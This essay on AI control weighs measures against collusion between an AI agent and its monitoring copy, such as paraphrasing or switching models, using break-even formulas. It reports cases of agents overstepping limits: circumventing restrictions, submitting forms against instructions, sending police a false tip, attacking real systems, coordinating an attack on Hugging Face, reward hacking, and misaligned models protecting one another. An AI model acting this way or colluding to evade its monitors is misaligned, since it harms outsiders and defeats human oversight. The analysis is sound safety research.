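Collusion is the extreme case of shared failure. If two copies of a model have the same hidden aim and act on it reliably, the copy that monitors will approve every action that serves the aim, and so will any additional copies. A different model won't automatically share the actor's aim, so changing the model counters collusion more directly than giving the monitor a fresh context, which doesn't change its aims.

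The experiments in this section tested honest errors, so none of them measured that benefit. Results about errors are also poor evidence of whether two models would collude. The models could make the same mistake in geometry without having any reason to cooperate, or make very different mistakes but have picked up similar aims from similar training.

Weakness matters here too, since a monitor that fails to recognise a harmful action passes it whether or not it is colluding:

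P(harmful action passes) = P(collusion) + P(no collusion) × P(honest miss)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy has a 5% chance of being a colluder, and that an honest copy misses 40% of harmful actions. The chance that a harmful action passes is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 43%. A weaker model that never colludes but misses 60% is worse on this measure.

The comparison can change if the actor tries repeatedly. A colluding copy would pass every attempt, whereas the weaker model would pass all five attempts only about 8% of the time if its misses were independent. But Eckhardt and Lee's result also applies to repeated attempts, so the weaker model may miss all five if they are of a kind it finds hard.

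## When the measures are worth their price

Suppose a measure would stop any collusion between the coding agent and its monitor, but also make the monitor miss a few more of the agent's honest mistakes. Whether a developer should adopt it depends mainly on how much of the bad work involves collusion and how much worse those cases are than the rest.

### The break-even share

The comparison uses four quantities:

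- q is the share of bad actions that involve collusion;
- g is the recall that the measure gains on those actions;
- δ is the recall that it loses on the other bad actions;
- H is the harm from missing a collusive action, divided by the harm from missing an ordinary one.

Take the harm from one ordinary miss as the unit. For each bad action, the measure prevents q·g·H units of harm on average and lets through (1 − q)·δ units that the monitor would otherwise have stopped. It pays when

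q·g·H > (1 − q)·δ

which is the same as q being larger than

q* = δ / (δ + g·H)

For an illustrative measure with g = 0.5 and δ = 0.03, the break-even share q* is:

| Harm of a collusive miss, relative to an ordinary one | Break-even share | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.7% | 1 bad action in 18 |
| 10 times | 0.6% | 1 in 170 |
| 100 times | 0.06% | 1 in 1,700 |

In the earlier example, where 100 of 10,000 actions are bad, a share of 5.7% means about six of the bad actions are collusive. The measure would catch three more of those six and miss three more of the other 94.

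A measure that only breaks up collusion can at best turn a colluding monitor into an honest one, so the gain g cannot exceed the fraction of harmful actions an honest monitor would catch. If that fraction is only 20%, g is at most 0.2, and the break-even share for equal harms rises to 13%.

The hardest quantity to estimate is q. An investigator who examined 52 representative bad actions and found no collusion could be 95% confident that q was below 5.7%. Lowering that bound to 0.06% would take about 5,000 such actions, again with no collusion found. The investigator would also have to recognise collusion, which transcripts rarely reveal, and select the actions at random, because a sample of actions that the monitor flagged would leave out those that a colluding monitor had passed.

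The evidence developers have published so far suggests that q is small. Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour, which includes uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and trying to alter a live database. The company blames overeagerness for each of its published examples. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and found no long-term strategic deception. But that monitoring was automated and could have missed deception. Anthropic has also collected case studies of misaligned models, whose behaviour includes protecting another model and mislabelling a transcript. So q may not be zero, and a small q can still matter if H is large.

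### Running costs and false alarms

Let k be the measure's running cost per bad action, in the same unit of one ordinary miss. The break-even share becomes

q* = (δ + k) / (δ + g·H)

Running costs matter most when the actor rarely misbehaves. If a paraphrasing model costs one cent per action and one action in 100 is bad, the developer spends $1 on paraphrasing for every bad action. If an ordinary miss costs $100, k is 0.01 and the break-even share for equal harms rises from 5.7% to 7.5%. If only one action in 1,000 is bad, k is 0.1 and the share rises to about 25%.

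The monitor in auto mode is cheap to run. Anthropic says it uses a small number of extra tokens for each action, and has stopped charging most subscribers for them. A paraphrasing model probably costs more, because it has to rewrite the agent's whole explanation, whereas a monitor can return a short verdict.

Handling false alarms can cost more than computing. If a measure raises the false alarm rate by one percentage point, it produces 99 more false alarms in the 10,000 actions. At the earlier example's invented figure of 15 minutes each, handling them takes about 25 hours. If an ordinary miss takes ten hours to repair, this adds about 0.025 to k and nearly doubles the break-even share for equal harms, to about 10%.

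A measure is much easier to justify when δ is zero or less. If δ is zero and the measure has no running cost, any collusion makes it worthwhile. If δ is negative, the measure also helps an honest monitor, so it is worthwhile even when q is zero, provided the gain in recall exceeds k. In the experiments on self-attribution bias, moving the review of bug fixes to a fresh context raised estimated recall by 41 percentage points. A gain that large would justify any running cost below 0.41 of an ordinary miss.

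A developer can also prevent a loss of recall by running the monitor twice, once on the original work and once on the altered version, and flagging an action if either run flags it. Together, the runs catch everything the first would have caught alone, so δ cannot be positive. The second run adds running costs and can add false alarms. If each run has a false alarm rate of 2%, the combined rate is between 2% and 4%, or up to 198 more false alarms in the 10,000 actions.

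### How much ordinary error monitors still miss

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, as deployed for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated conversations with five to nine customer messages each, including awkward situations such as a customer remembering a dairy allergy just before confirming an order. An AI judge reviewed every conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. People then read the full transcripts to find what the system had missed.

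In one batch, the gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people had found. In a second batch, of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects. The samples are small, so the true recall could be as high as 55% in the first batch and 14% in the second.

The judge had flagged many of these problems. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes concerned the customer's cart or order confirmation. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it marked 113 of those 114 conversations down for brand voice. The gate did not use the scores, and stopped a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

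The judge recognised the faults and wrote them down, but the surrounding software discarded its notes, so this failure was neither an honest miss nor collusion. Paraphrasing the conversations or replacing the judge would not have made the gate flag any of them. Connecting the notes to the gate would have done so, but we don't know how many false alarms it would have raised, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many notes were right. A gate that acted on every note would have stopped 57% of the conversations.

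The researchers also show how little a quiet monitor reveals about the number of bad actions. If its recall and false alarm rate are known,

true share of bad actions = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

If a monitor with a recall of 20% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 10% of actions, the estimated share of bad actions is about 47%. If it flags nothing, the formula cannot recover the true share. The figures from the ordering agent may exaggerate the problem, because the program favoured situations that require remembering earlier parts of a conversation, where the judge was weakest. Human review was also imperfect. When two people independently checked 80 of the conversations, one flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common.

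BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent study that was a harder test of auto mode than Anthropic's own. It used 128 scenarios based on four tasks, one of which was cleaning up branches. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%.

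The published rates imply that 51 of those 115 actions never reached the monitor, because auto mode lets some kinds of action through without review, so no change to what the monitor reads could have caught them. The monitor missed the other 64, which were 70% of the 91 dangerous actions it reviewed. It also blocked 32% of the acceptable actions it reviewed. Claude Opus labelled the actions, with some human checking, and different labels for the ambiguous cases would change these rates.

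Anthropic's miss rates were much lower, at 17% for real overeager actions and, according to gu-log (2026), 5.7% for 1,000 planted attempts to send data out of the company. This gap fits Anthropic's finding that the monitor mostly misjudges what users have consented to. Better information about the user's intentions could therefore prevent more harm than a measure against collusion, especially if that measure lowers recall by three points. That would raise the miss rate for overeager actions from 17% to 20%, so the monitor would miss nearly a fifth more of them.

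### What would have caught the incidents of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several occasions when Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. The company found minimal real-world impact and calls most of the behaviour "persistence". Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*, explains persistence as a model working around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task.

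Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* goes through the cases one by one. No monitor approves an action in any of them, so nothing in the account points to collusion. The remedies in this table are inferences from what happened:

| What a model did | What would probably have caught it |
|---|---|
| Ran commands on a university's server after an error in its public analysis tool | A check of permissions for outside systems |
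| Submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it | A check that the form was the practice copy |
| Submitted forms despite instructions to stop before the last step | Software that blocks submission |
| Sent police a false tip about a murder | A reviewer that considers harm to outsiders |
| Obtained data without paying the required fee | More context, including the rules for access |
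| Got around a limit on a web tool | Stricter limits in the tool itself |

When the model submitted forms too early, it expected another confirmation page. A copy of the model reading the same page might have expected one too, which would be a common-mode failure. Software that blocks submission does not depend on how either model reads the page.

The false tip shows the limits of checking an agent only against its instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms. An honest monitor that checked the action against these rules could have approved it. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

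Faster human follow-up would not have stopped the tip, but it would have let the police discard it sooner. The model sent it on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police learned of it on October 7. A spam filter had kept the tip from reaching investigators, but a more convincing false report could have misled them for more than two months.

Anthropic responded mostly by restricting what its models can reach. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the company dropped some tests, moved others offline and limited its web tools. It has also built monitors that act immediately. One, which Anthropic describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic replayed the October cases, its new safeguards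 stopped all of them. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards would stop new kinds of incident, since Anthropic already knew what these cases looked like.

### A case where separation would have helped

Separating the monitor from the actor's reasoning would have mattered in a more serious set of incidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Each run involved a single instance, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. It attributed the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models tended to explain away signs that the systems were real.

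Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would have caught two but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The auto mode monitor, which does not see the agent's prose, would have blocked Mythos 5 and caught one of the other incidents. It mostly failed on the remaining one, which involved an internal research model and which the reasoning monitors caught.

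A fresh context helped even with the same model. Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the tool results from the attack, one at a time and without the preceding conversation. These instances were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. Separation would have improved detection of this failure, which involved no collusion, so δ would have been negative. The evidence comes from very few incidents, and the two kinds of monitor differ in more than whether they read the reasoning.

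Human follow-up was slow here too. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of relevant ones, including an incident from January that the company found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them.

### Takeover or recklessness

Some researchers give priority to the risk that AI models will act together to take control from people. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training models from human feedback, warned in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes a "swarm" of models that might try to overthrow a government. In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic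 loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He stressed that such numbers are personal judgements.

The warning is about the size of the risk, not about whether paraphrasing or any other measure reduces it. Christiano's percentages also aren't estimates of q, because q is a share of bad actions and a takeover would be a single event. It is simpler to compare yearly losses for such an event. If a company's agents take a million bad actions a year and a measure lowers recall by three percentage points, the monitor misses 30,000 more of them, which costs $3 million at $100 per miss. If the measure also lowers the yearly chance of a takeover by one in a million, it is worth using as long as a takeover would do more than $3 trillion of damage, and most people would put the damage far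 higher.

This calculation makes a strong case for measures that reduce the chance of a takeover even slightly, but it is hard to know whether a particular measure does. Two models that already share an aim may be able to collude without any signal that paraphrasing could remove. A measure could even raise the risk if it hid evidence that an honest monitor would have used to stop an attack. When the possible harm is this large, a tiny error in either direction in estimating a measure's effect on the risk outweighs all its ordinary drawbacks, so the comparison depends on how good the evidence is that the measure works.

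Other researchers expect more harm from reckless or erratic agents. Hägele and colleagues concluded from their hot mess study that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Anthropic does not rank the two dangers, but its September assessment supports part of this view. During one of those exercises, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of such known failures can be.

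Serious accidents also raise the break-even share, because they increase the average harm from an ordinary miss. Suppose a collusive miss is 100 times as harmful as a typical ordinary one, but one ordinary miss in 1,000 is a disaster 10,000 times as harmful as the rest. The average ordinary miss is then about 11 times as harmful as a typical one, so H falls from 100 to about 9. With g = 0.5 and δ = 0.03, the break-even share rises from 0.06% to about 0.7%.

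The two sides can read the same event differently. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses reward hacking, tasks that offered no safe way to stop, and unauthorised communication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic. Christiano argues that the attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, but that the agents had no ambition to take over and did not see people as obstacles.

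The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate without being told to, but much weaker evidence that monitors collude with the agents they check. It also suggests that recklessness and harmful coordination may share a cause. In a simplified simulation of the attack, none of the Claude production models that Anthropic tested attacked Hugging Face, but a variant trained in a way that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. Reducing reward hacking in training might therefore reduce both.

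A developer can settle this dispute separately for each kind of action, because q and H vary with what the agent is doing. For routine work such as cleaning up branches, the models would gain little by colluding, so a measure that lowers recall is hard to justify. Measures are easier to justify for changes to the monitoring system itself, because a colluding pair could use such a change to hide everything that followed. If 50 of the 10,000 actions are of that kind, running the monitor on both the original and a paraphrased version of each adds only 50 reviews and 50 paraphrases, and doesn't lower the recall of the original review.
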